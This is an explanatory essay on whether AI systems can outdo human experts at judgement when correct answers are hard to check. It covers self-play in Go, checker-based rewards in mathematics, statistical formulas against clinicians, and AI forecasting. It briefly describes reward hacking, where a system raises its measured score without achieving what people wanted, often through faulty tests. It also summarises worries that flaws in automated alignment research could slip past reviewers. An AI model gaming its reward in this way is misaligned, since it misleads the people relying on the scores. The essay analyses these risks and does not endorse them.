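# Can learned systems surpass human experts in matters of judgement that have no clear right answer?

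## What does "superhuman" mean where answers are hard to check?

A learned system is a computer program that picks up its skill from examples or practice, rather than following rules that somebody wrote out. The best-known ones today are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large bodies of text. Researchers call a learned system superhuman when it does better than people on some stated measure. This is easy to judge in chess, because the rules determine who has won and everybody knows who the best players are. Computers matched the best human players at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, according to Tom Cunningham's *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023).

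Most questions on which people seek advice have no answer that anyone can look up, such as whether a firm should enter a new market, whether a patient should have an operation, which research question deserves the next five years, or whether a tax is fair. People spend whole careers getting better at such judgements. But without answers to check against, no one can test a claim that a machine has surpassed the experts until someone specifies which people it has surpassed and by what measure.

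Claims that AI outperforms humans often don't specify which humans. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines definitions of artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person in every area, and finds this omission to be the decisive weakness of definitions based on performance. Because these definitions only require the machine to beat "humans", a claimant can pick a convenient comparison group. A program that writes, codes and analyses better than the average person then meets the definition, regardless of what a good novelist or engineer would think of its work. The claimant can also widen or narrow the set of tasks after the fact. These choices don't make the measured performance false, as the paper grants, but they allow the word "superhuman" to imply more than the measurement supports.

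### When anyone learns the right answer

Choosing a standard to score judgements against is harder. The ideal standard is ground truth, an answer that does not depend on the judge's opinion. How and when people obtain it varies greatly between domains.

In some fields, a learned system can find out at once whether it succeeded. A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and a proof checker (a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument) accepts or rejects a proof. Checking takes very little computation, so a machine can fail and try again millions of times.

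An election forecast can't be checked until the votes are counted. The result is then usually beyond dispute, but one result is weak evidence of how good a probability forecast was, because someone who gave the winner a 40 per cent chance may have judged the race well. Scoring forecasters therefore takes many questions and a long time. The delay also hurts human experts. Drawing on older work by Shanteau and by Tetlock, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) notes that expertise is strongest where problems can be broken into parts, standards are verifiable and feedback is regular, and that it tends to break down in areas such as long-range political prediction. So human experts may be easier to beat where scoring is slow, and a machine could outperform them there and still forecast poorly.

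For many decisions, we can observe only the outcome of the option someone chose. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses the standard example of bail. A judge can find out whether a released defendant comes back to court, but not whether a defendant refused bail would have. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, where a label is the recorded outcome from which a program learns. Let X be what the file records about the defendant, Y = 1 a failure to appear, and D = 1 a decision to release. The court wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of failure for anyone with that file. Its records yield only P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance among those with that file whom a judge thought safe enough to release.

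When a judge is compared with a program, this gap affects cases where they disagree. The records include an outcome if the judge released somebody the program would have jailed, but not if the judge jailed somebody the program would have released. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also considers cases where the judge may have acted on information missing from the file. For some ways of counting errors, the paper can then give only a range for performance. A single figure requires assuming, among other things, that for people with similar files the missing outcomes are no different from the recorded ones.

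The same problem arises in medicine and business. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) defines the effect of acting as Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the outcome if an institution acts and Y(0) is the outcome if it does not. For any one patient or defendant, only one of the two outcomes can be observed. A randomised trial can still estimate the average effect, because chance decides who receives the treatment. But a company that bought its largest rival made that decision only once, so it has no such average.

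No event will ever settle questions of ethics, philosophy or taste. Two people may agree on every fact about euthanasia and still disagree about whether a law permitting it is right. Some philosophers hold that such questions have true answers and others deny it, but neither side can produce an answer key.

These differences exist within professions as much as between them. A surgeon learns within hours whether the tumour came out and within years whether the patient survived, but she never learns how he would have done without the operation. The hospital's records could not show whether three extra months were worth the pain, however long anyone kept them.

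### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Researchers in AI safety usually sort tasks differently, by how well people can judge the work. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. The examples are drawing a conclusion about what a research paper implies and, more surprisingly, identifying objects in images.

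Object recognition counts as fuzzy because it is hard to specify what makes a picture a picture of a bus. People can still supervise a machine at this task easily, because they can tell at a glance whether a bus is there. The paper considers writing fuzzy but easy to supervise too, since people can give a reliable training signal. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement of the answer is systematically flawed. Asking more judges helps when their errors are random, but not when they all make the same mistake. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light travelled. Physicists held this belief until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced them to give it up.

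Bowkis and colleagues worry that automated alignment research, which attempts to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, could contain errors that reviewers miss. The hard-to-supervise tasks they name are matters of judgement, such as how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about behaviour elsewhere, how to combine the evidence from ten studies that share an assumption, and which line of research to fund. Even tasks that look well defined involve many such judgements. A program that probes another model for bad behaviour, for example, has to select which behaviours to look for and interpret what it finds.

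The word "fuzzy" covers two situations in which "superhuman judgement" means different things. In the first, a true answer exists but is out of reach. Jan Leike, from whom Bowkis and colleagues take the spectrum, says in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the ground truth "is out there somewhere" and that researchers build proxies for it. Sometimes finding the answer may be possible but too dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the Institute's alignment team, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". An obvious example is giving a powerful AI system the chance to do serious harm to see whether it would. In all these cases, "better than the best expert" has a definite meaning even if no one can measure it. On a question of ethics or taste, there may be no true answer, and then the meaning of the phrase depends on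 the standard people agree to use.

### How the systems learn

Imitation learning trains a system to predict what people would say or do. A language model starts this way, by learning to predict how passages of human text continue. Cunningham notes that when a company pays people to write sample answers and trains the model on them, this is still imitation, but of a narrower group. He derives five mechanisms by which an imitator might surpass the people it learns from, although it would seem limited to their level.

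Reinforcement learning scores a system's answers and trains it to produce high-scoring answers more often. In a game, the score is the result. In mathematics and programming, it can be a verifiable reward, computed by an automatic check such as a proof checker or a unit test (a short program that tests whether other code does its job). Where no such check exists, developers commonly train a reward model to predict human preferences from people's choices between answers, then use its predictions as scores. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that such an evaluator can grade an answer without a reference answer, but its standard still comes from the data and criteria that people supplied. The paper also warns that reward hacking, in which the system raises the measured score without improving what people wanted to measure, matters more as scoring relies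 more on learned proxies.

### Four grades of superhuman

Cunningham also sets out precisely what "superhuman" could mean. For each question in a set, a is the correct answer, c is the computer's answer, and hᵢ is the answer of person i, out of n people. An error is the difference between an answer and a. Squaring it removes the sign and gives large errors more weight, and E[ ] is the average over all the questions. Cunningham compares the computer's mean squared error, E[(a − c)²], with four human benchmarks, and counts a tie as superhuman. His formulas contain small slips (two of them divide by n after summing over m people, and the last takes a minimum over signed errors). The corrected formulas are as follows.

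| Grade | Whom the computer must match | Bar for E[(a − c)²] | Bar in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average person | (1/n) Σᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] | 17.3 |
| Medium | the people's averaged answer | E[(a − (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ)²] | 5 |
| Strong | the best single person | minᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] | 8.5 |
| Super-strong | whoever is best on each question | E[minᵢ (a − hᵢ)²] | 1 |

Suppose three experts each estimate two quantities. Their errors are +1, −4 and +6 on the first and, in the same order, −5, +1 and −5 on the second. The bar for the weak grade is the average of the six squared errors, 17.3. The medium grade uses the average of the experts' answers. Their errors partly cancel, leaving +1 on the first quantity and −3 on the second, so the bar is the mean of 1 and 9, which is 5. The strong grade uses the best individual expert. The experts' mean squared errors are 13, 8.5 and 30.5, so the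 bar is 8.5. If it were possible to always pick the expert who happened to be closest, the error would be 1 on both quantities and the bar would be 1.

A system with a mean squared error of 6 would beat both the average expert and the best one, so it would be superhuman by the weak and strong grades. It would lose to the average of the three experts' answers, which is easy to calculate, and to whichever expert was closest on each question, so it would fall short of the medium and super-strong grades.

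Despite their names, the bars are only partly ordered by difficulty. The weak bar is never harder than the others, and the super-strong bar is never easier than the strong one, but Cunningham says that medium and strong can't be ranked in general. Averaging helps when people's errors point in different directions. If the three experts had missed by +4, +5 and +6 on both questions, their averaged answer would have scored 25, worse than the best expert's 16. The medium bar can even be harder than the super-strong one. If two people miss by +4 and −4, their average is exactly right, though each of them is off by 4.

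The super-strong bar also depends on hindsight, since no committee knows in advance which member to believe on each question. It gets harder to meet as the group grows, because if ten thousand people guess, at least one will come close by luck on nearly every question. Cunningham finds this bar the most interesting, and it may be for theory. Someone choosing between a machine and a panel of experts should probably care more about the medium bar, because a panel can actually average its members' answers.

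### When there is no answer to subtract

Every one of these formulas contains a, the correct answer, and without it there is no error to square. The same difficulty arises in *Noise*, a book on unwanted variation in human judgement by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors. Its case for reducing such variation rests on an equation for error, but in a passage quoted in Prospect's review, *Signal failure*, the book concedes that the equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", because error presupposes a true value. The reviewer objects that sentencing is exactly this kind of judgement, which seems right. Two judges who hand down different terms for the same crime may be treating people unfairly, but the difference does not show that either has missed the correct sentence.

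Many tests of AI treat human answers as the ground truth, so, as Cunningham observes, nobody would notice if a machine surpassed people. Sometimes the truth can be established in another way. Whether a dog stood in front of the camera is a fact that people labelling photographs can get wrong, so one could take new photographs and record what was there, or blur old ones whose contents are known. This doesn't work for the meaning of a sentence, because a sentence means, more or less, what its readers take it to mean. A machine can be more consistent than any one reader, but it is hard to see how it could be right while readers as a whole were wrong.

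Elsewhere, people use substitutes. The most respectable is a later outcome, but it may measure the wrong thing. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) collects cases in which the recorded outcome stands in for what the decision-makers cared about: the cost of care for medical need, re-arrest for reoffending, a supervisor's review for performance at work. Cost is used to measure need because it is readily available in billing records, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* explains. A system could predict costs better than any doctor and still be worse at identifying who is ill.

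In a rating, people say which answer they think is better. *benchmarking real work* calls human grading one gold standard for fuzzy tasks and suggests, for instance, asking the maintainers of a software project whether they would accept a change that an AI wrote. But ratings measure approval, and the comparison may be unfair. Cunningham cites an experiment in which people preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time. The raters had explicit criteria, and he could not tell whether the human writers had been trying to meet them.

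A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a grader uses to score an answer. It makes the raters' reasons explicit, but moves the judgement into choosing the criteria and weights. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* favours turning experts' criteria into formal procedures, but warns against reducing complex evaluation to a naive single number.

We can check a system's consistency without knowing the right answer. If it gives a project a 70 per cent chance of success, then 40 per cent when somebody lists the same facts in a different order, it has made an error whether or not the project succeeds. Passing this test proves less than failing it, since a system can repeat the same mistake every time.

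Debate is a form of scalable oversight, the general name for methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided. Two systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, in the hope that the judge will see a weak step more easily once an opponent points it out. Bowkis and colleagues think that debate might expose a flawed answer through a single crucial point, but caution that experts may disagree about that point.

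All five require more effort or trust than a unit test, and this biases the evidence. *benchmarking real work* argues that developers can easily train their models to improve on many of the tasks in published tests, so the scores tend to overstate the models' general ability. It supports this by observing that models seem to do worse on tasks that people grade by hand, but it describes this evidence as anecdotal.

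## Why did learned systems surpass people where outcomes are clear?

A program that learns by copying expert Go players gets credit for choosing the expert's move, even if that move loses the game. A program trained on results is rewarded for moves that lead to wins and penalised for moves that lead to losses, whatever an expert would have played. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warn that expert data may limit the performance of systems that learn from it. They built a program to test whether a system could do without such data.

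### Self-play in Go and chess

Their company, DeepMind, had already built AlphaGo, which defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and completely random play (DeepMind, 2017).

AlphaGo Zero uses a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. For any board position, the network gives a probability p for each possible move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The adjustable numbers start out random, so both outputs are useless at first. Training then repeats a cycle of four steps.

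1. Before each move, the program looks ahead by running 1,600 simulations. In each one it follows the moves with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average forecast for the positions it has already reached through a move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. A move with P = 0.4 and three earlier visits gets a bonus proportional to 0.1, while an untried move with P = 0.2 gets 0.2. The search therefore keeps returning to moves that turn out well but also tries neglected ones.
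2. The program picks its move according to these visits, favouring the moves it visited most. The visit counts, converted into probabilities π, usually point to much stronger moves than the network's own p.
3. The game runs to its end and the rules determine the winner. For each position, the program records z = +1 if the player to move went on to win and z = −1 if that player lost.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring v closer to z and p closer to π. It does this by reducing (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a penalty that stops the network's numbers from growing too large. If the network had forecast +0.2 for a player who then lost, the first term would be (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The adjusted network guides the search in the next round of games.

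A program can learn from an opponent that knows no more than it does because looking ahead finds better moves than the network's first choice, and because the final score shows which side won, however badly both played. Looking ahead raised the finished network's Elo rating from 3,055 to 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games.

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 out of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. No person played in either match, so the claim that AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human players rests on its wins over programs that had beaten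 them, but the margins were wide enough that the claim seems reasonably safe.

Silver and colleagues also compared copying with self-play more directly by training a second network of the same design to predict expert moves. This network became better than the self-taught one at predicting both professionals' moves and who would win their games. The self-taught player still beat it within 24 hours of starting training. Agreement with experts was therefore a poor guide to which player was stronger, which matters for every field that usually tests systems this way.

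The self-taught program rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It also learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in its training.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, credits it as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish, a conventional chess program, while evaluating about 80,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It could do this because it was better at picking out the positions worth examining, a skill that most people would call judgement in a human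 player.

### Rewards from a checker

In mathematics and programming, proof checkers and unit tests can supply a verifiable reward, even though there is no opponent to play against. Developers start with a language model that has already learned from human text, because a system that began by writing random symbols would almost never produce a valid proof and so would earn almost no reward. The model attempts each problem several times, and the checker marks every attempt.

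*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used way of learning from these marks, which compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. A correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The method subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are.

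Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these scores. Nobody has to show the model a correct solution, or even know one, as long as the checker can identify correct attempts.

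| Correct attempts out of 8 | Each correct attempt gets | Each wrong attempt gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a strong effect, so a model can come to rely on an approach it first found by luck. But if all eight attempts fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

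The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an early public demonstration in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). It trained a language model with automatic rewards and no human examples of how to reason. The model's score on the 2024 edition of a demanding American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

### What this training needs

Training uses the check constantly, so it has to be quick and easy to repeat without limit. AlphaGo Zero's first run completed about 19 games a second. A doctor who treated twenty patients a day, and learned how each of them fared, would need some 670 years to collect as many results as that whole run. The check also has to be accurate, or the system will learn to produce wrong answers that pass it.

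Learning from outcomes also requires some attempts to succeed. Every finished game of Go has a winner, so even random play produces something to learn from. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has about an 8 per cent chance of solving it at least once in a group of eight attempts. If it succeeds once in ten thousand attempts, that chance is below 0.1 per cent, and nearly all the computation is wasted.

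Finally, a system can surpass people only if their play is imperfect. An attentive child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no program can learn to beat her. In Go, AlphaGo Zero finished 1,446 Elo points above the version that defeated Lee, so the best human play must have been far from perfect.

### Mathematics in late 2026

Mathematics meets these conditions unusually well. AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems", according to Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. They specialize in writing proofs that computers can check, and they are not uncritical enthusiasts, since the same essay warns against rushing to put all of mathematics into code.

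FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch AI had declared the test saturated (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). The two scores come from slightly different problem sets, but this hardly affects the comparison.

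Open problems are better evidence of surpassing people than test problems like these, because they have no known answer to copy. The best known are the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution on 8 September to the one about the equations that describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a smooth flow can break down, with its speed rising to infinity in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents running an unreleased model produced the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

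OpenAI published the proof both as a manuscript and in Lean, a programming language with its own proof checker. Three days later, the Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled", but under its rules it can consider a prize only after the proof has been in print for two years and is generally accepted. The proof uses an outside force acting on the fluid, which the official problem allows. On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge claimed to have shown that a breakdown can occur with no outside force. Nobody can fully check their result until they release a missing file of numerical data.

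It is harder to say how far OpenAI's system surpassed human mathematicians. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), specialists said they had sensed the answer was near. Buckmaster and Alpöge had released AI-assisted results on related equations hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on their work, and OpenAI denied that it had. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the solution a milestone but notes that the paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together.

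Also on 20 November, Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread along the number line, was one that no mathematician had proved. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes Alpöge's own account, in which he chose the approach and Claude then "far outpaced me". It is not known whether Claude could have found the proof without his choice of approach.

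In October OpenAI announced that a model had solved the first part of the Millennium problem on Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces of physics. In November five outside physicists convened by the company said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked whether the Lean code matched the problem, but did not claim to understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI has not shared. The proof extends Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the first part by the 1990s. The second part has no such work to build on, and he expects it to take much longer. If he is right, the model supplied a great deal of expert labour that nobody had been available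 to do, rather than insight beyond the reach of experts.

The broadest evidence is also the least thoroughly checked. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model. About 45 per cent came with some code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By 12 November three of the papers without code had been withdrawn over a sign error, and nobody had systematically tested the code that came with the rest.

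Mathematicians also want a proof to help them understand the result. Almost nobody had doubted the Riemann hypothesis, and James Maynard of Oxford, who was 98 or 99 per cent sure of the new proof, said that "we really wanted to know why it was true". He also had trouble understanding the Navier–Stokes proof. Lean makes these results trustworthy by checking the proofs, but it can't score an explanation, so it provides no direct training signal for explaining them. Skill at proving may or may not carry over to explaining.

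### When the check is wrong

Even a proof checker can fail. Lean depends on a small core program, the kernel, which tests each step of a proof against basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that the kernel has had bugs. However, programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

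A more likely failure is a valid proof of the wrong statement. According to a Xena post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 OpenAI theorems come with Lean code, and in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that the main theorem had been checked.

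The Riemann proof passed much stricter tests. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's 17 million lines of code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in the library. Several separate checkers then accepted the proof. People no longer have to follow the argument, only to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend.

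Programming has weaker checks, because a unit test covers only the cases that its author thought of. In SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of AI programming, models try to repair faults in real software, and unit tests are used to check each repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems, 27.6 per cent of the set, that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these, or about one in six of the whole set, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as flawed (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update to Epoch AI's own mathematics benchmark that addressed errors in 42 per cent of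 all FrontierMath problems.

Faulty tests do more harm in training than in an examination. Suppose a flawed test had rejected one of the two correct attempts in the earlier example. The one recorded success would get +2.65, while the rejected correct program would get −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones, so training would push the model away from a right answer. A test that accepts wrong programs is worse, because it encourages reward hacking.

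### Formulas against experts

Simple formulas based on past outcomes matched or beat experts long before neural networks played Go, and in matters much closer to everyday judgement. *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, by the psychologist Paul Meehl (1954), reviewed about twenty studies that compared the predictions of trained professionals with those of such formulas, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole or how well a student would do. In all but one, the formula did at least about as well as the professional.

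Such a formula weights each fact in the file and adds up the results. A statistician chooses the weights that give the smallest mean squared error on past cases with recorded outcomes. This calculation is much simpler than AlphaGo Zero's training, but both are based on actual outcomes rather than experts' judgements.

Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that the weights don't need to be good. He put every fact on a common scale and added them with equal weights. For example, an applicant with a test score one standard deviation above average, references half a deviation below and grades two above would score 1 − 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. In one of his examples, clinicians used personality tests to judge whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. The average clinician's judgements correlated at 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, where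 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Equal weights reached 0.34, and weights fitted to outcomes reached 0.46. Even a model built to predict the clinicians' own judgements did slightly better than the clinicians.

The result for equal weights suggests that much of the formula's advantage comes from consistency. A formula always gives the same answer for the same file, while a clinician may weigh the same facts differently at different times. But Dawes's formulas only did the arithmetic, and people still had to use their expertise to decide which facts to include and whether each should count for or against.

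Later reviews found a smaller advantage than the more enthusiastic accounts suggest. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than professionals on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and professionals did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In most of the other studies, the two were about equally accurate. Professionals did worse relative to the formulas when they had interview material to draw on.

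*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared expert judgement with formulas in hiring and university admissions. When experts combined the information about job candidates in their heads, their assessments had a correlation of 0.28 with later job performance. When a formula combined it, the correlation was 0.44, an improvement of more than 50 per cent. If scores and performance follow the usual bell curve, an employer picking the better of two candidates would choose correctly about 59 per cent of the time with the experts' assessments and about 65 per cent with the formula. That gain is useful to a large employer, though it is far smaller than a 100–0 victory. Selective labels also limit these figures, since employers record performance only for the people they hired.

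Cunningham finds it surprising that computers beat experts at clinical judgement in the 1950s but took another seventy years to match people at many other tasks. His explanation is that the early formulas worked on problems with few facts and many cases. A photograph or a page of text contains far more facts than anyone could weigh with such a formula, and programs have only recently learned to deal with them.

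The results do not explain why some experts are so good. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and nurses who made excellent decisions in seconds. Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out to find where they disagreed, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available signs to predict what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice in it with prompt and clear feedback. Fire commanders and chess players meet both conditions, but stock pickers do not, and their confidence is no guide to their accuracy.

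Delayed feedback is less of a problem for a formula than for a person. A recruiter who learns after two years that a candidate has done badly will struggle to connect this with anything she noticed at the interview, whereas a statistician can fit a formula to ten years of files in an afternoon, if the outcomes were recorded. But if the facts in the files have little to do with how people later perform, neither a larger archive nor more careful fitting will help much.

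## Do AI systems now forecast world events better than the best people?

Forecasting lies between games and proofs, which a machine can check at once, and questions of value, which nobody can ever check. Predicting whether a government will fall by June takes judgement, because there is no formula for weighing the evidence, but the prediction can be checked once June arrives.

Superforecasters are people with proven records among the most accurate forecasters of world events. In a 2015 study described by Hindustan Times, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. By September 2026 the best AI systems were roughly level with superforecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. The evidence that AI systems are better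 is much weaker, and almost nobody has tested them on the kinds of forecast that advice depends on.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 0.9 to an event that happened scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, while someone who gave it 0.7 scores 0.09. If the event hadn't happened, they would have scored 0.81 and 0.49.

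The bolder forecaster did better on the event that happened, but bolder forecasts don't do better in general. Suppose both forecasters answer many questions about events that happen 70 per cent of the time. The one who always says 0.9 averages 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, exactly what she would get by always saying 0.5. The one who always says 0.7 averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster can improve on 0.21 only by knowing something that helps distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't.

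A Brier score of 0.21 would be poor for predicting whether the sun will rise but excellent for predicting coin tosses. To compare forecasters fairly, we need to either give them all the same questions or correct for difficulty, and much of the argument about AI forecasting is about that correction.

### How a forecasting system works

Most forecasting systems are ordinary language models run by a program that guides them through research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, describes the one built by the company Cassi AI. The program splits a question into sub-questions and writes search queries for them. It then retrieves documents and discards any that are irrelevant or out of date. Several language models forecast separately, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a final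 probability.

Much simpler programs also work. The forecasting site Metaculus runs dozens of its own, which it calls bots, and its *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) gives their instructions. Each bot searches the news once, then answers a prompt of about 30 lines that covers how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could turn out to be no or yes. The bot answers the prompt five times and combines the results.

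Combining forecasts helps because errors in different directions cancel, which is also why Cunningham's medium grade is often hard to reach. If three models give 0.55, 0.6 and 0.9, their median is 0.6, and the 0.9 has little influence. But the extra forecasts have to be good. When Metaculus combined its contestants into teams, groups of two to ten leading bots did better than the best bot alone, and much larger groups did worse.

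Many developers also adjust a bot's final probabilities. If events the bot rated 90 per cent likely have happened only 80 per cent of the time, it makes sense to lower its next forecast of 90 per cent. A common method, Platt scaling, fits a curve to past forecasts and outcomes. In a review of its own and others' research, Metaculus (2026) reports that this lowered bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes/no questions.

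Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked FutureSearch, a commercial system, how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave an estimate of 7 per cent, citing 212 sources. A rival system, Preseen, gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10 per cent, depending on how she read the question. Nobody will know for years whether any of them was right, but the agreement is striking given that human superforecasters can charge thousands of dollars and take weeks.

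Systems like these may not have good judgement in the ordinary sense. A forecaster who works with Preseen argues in Telling the Future (2026) that AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but that judgement matters less to forecasting than he used to think. People often rely on judgement because the full analysis would take them too long. An AI system can do that analysis. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's election board. If he is right, a machine could match the best forecasters mainly by analysing questions more thoroughly.

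### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing forecasting test with questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from public data such as share prices. The rest are market questions, taken from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often concern novel, one-off events, while dataset questions favour forecasters who can look up the most data.

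In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. Cassi AI's system was the most accurate, and comparing it with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41 per cent of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. None of these systems differs detectably from the superforecasters by the usual standard of 0.05. This does not show that they are equal, because a test with few questions can miss a real difference. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

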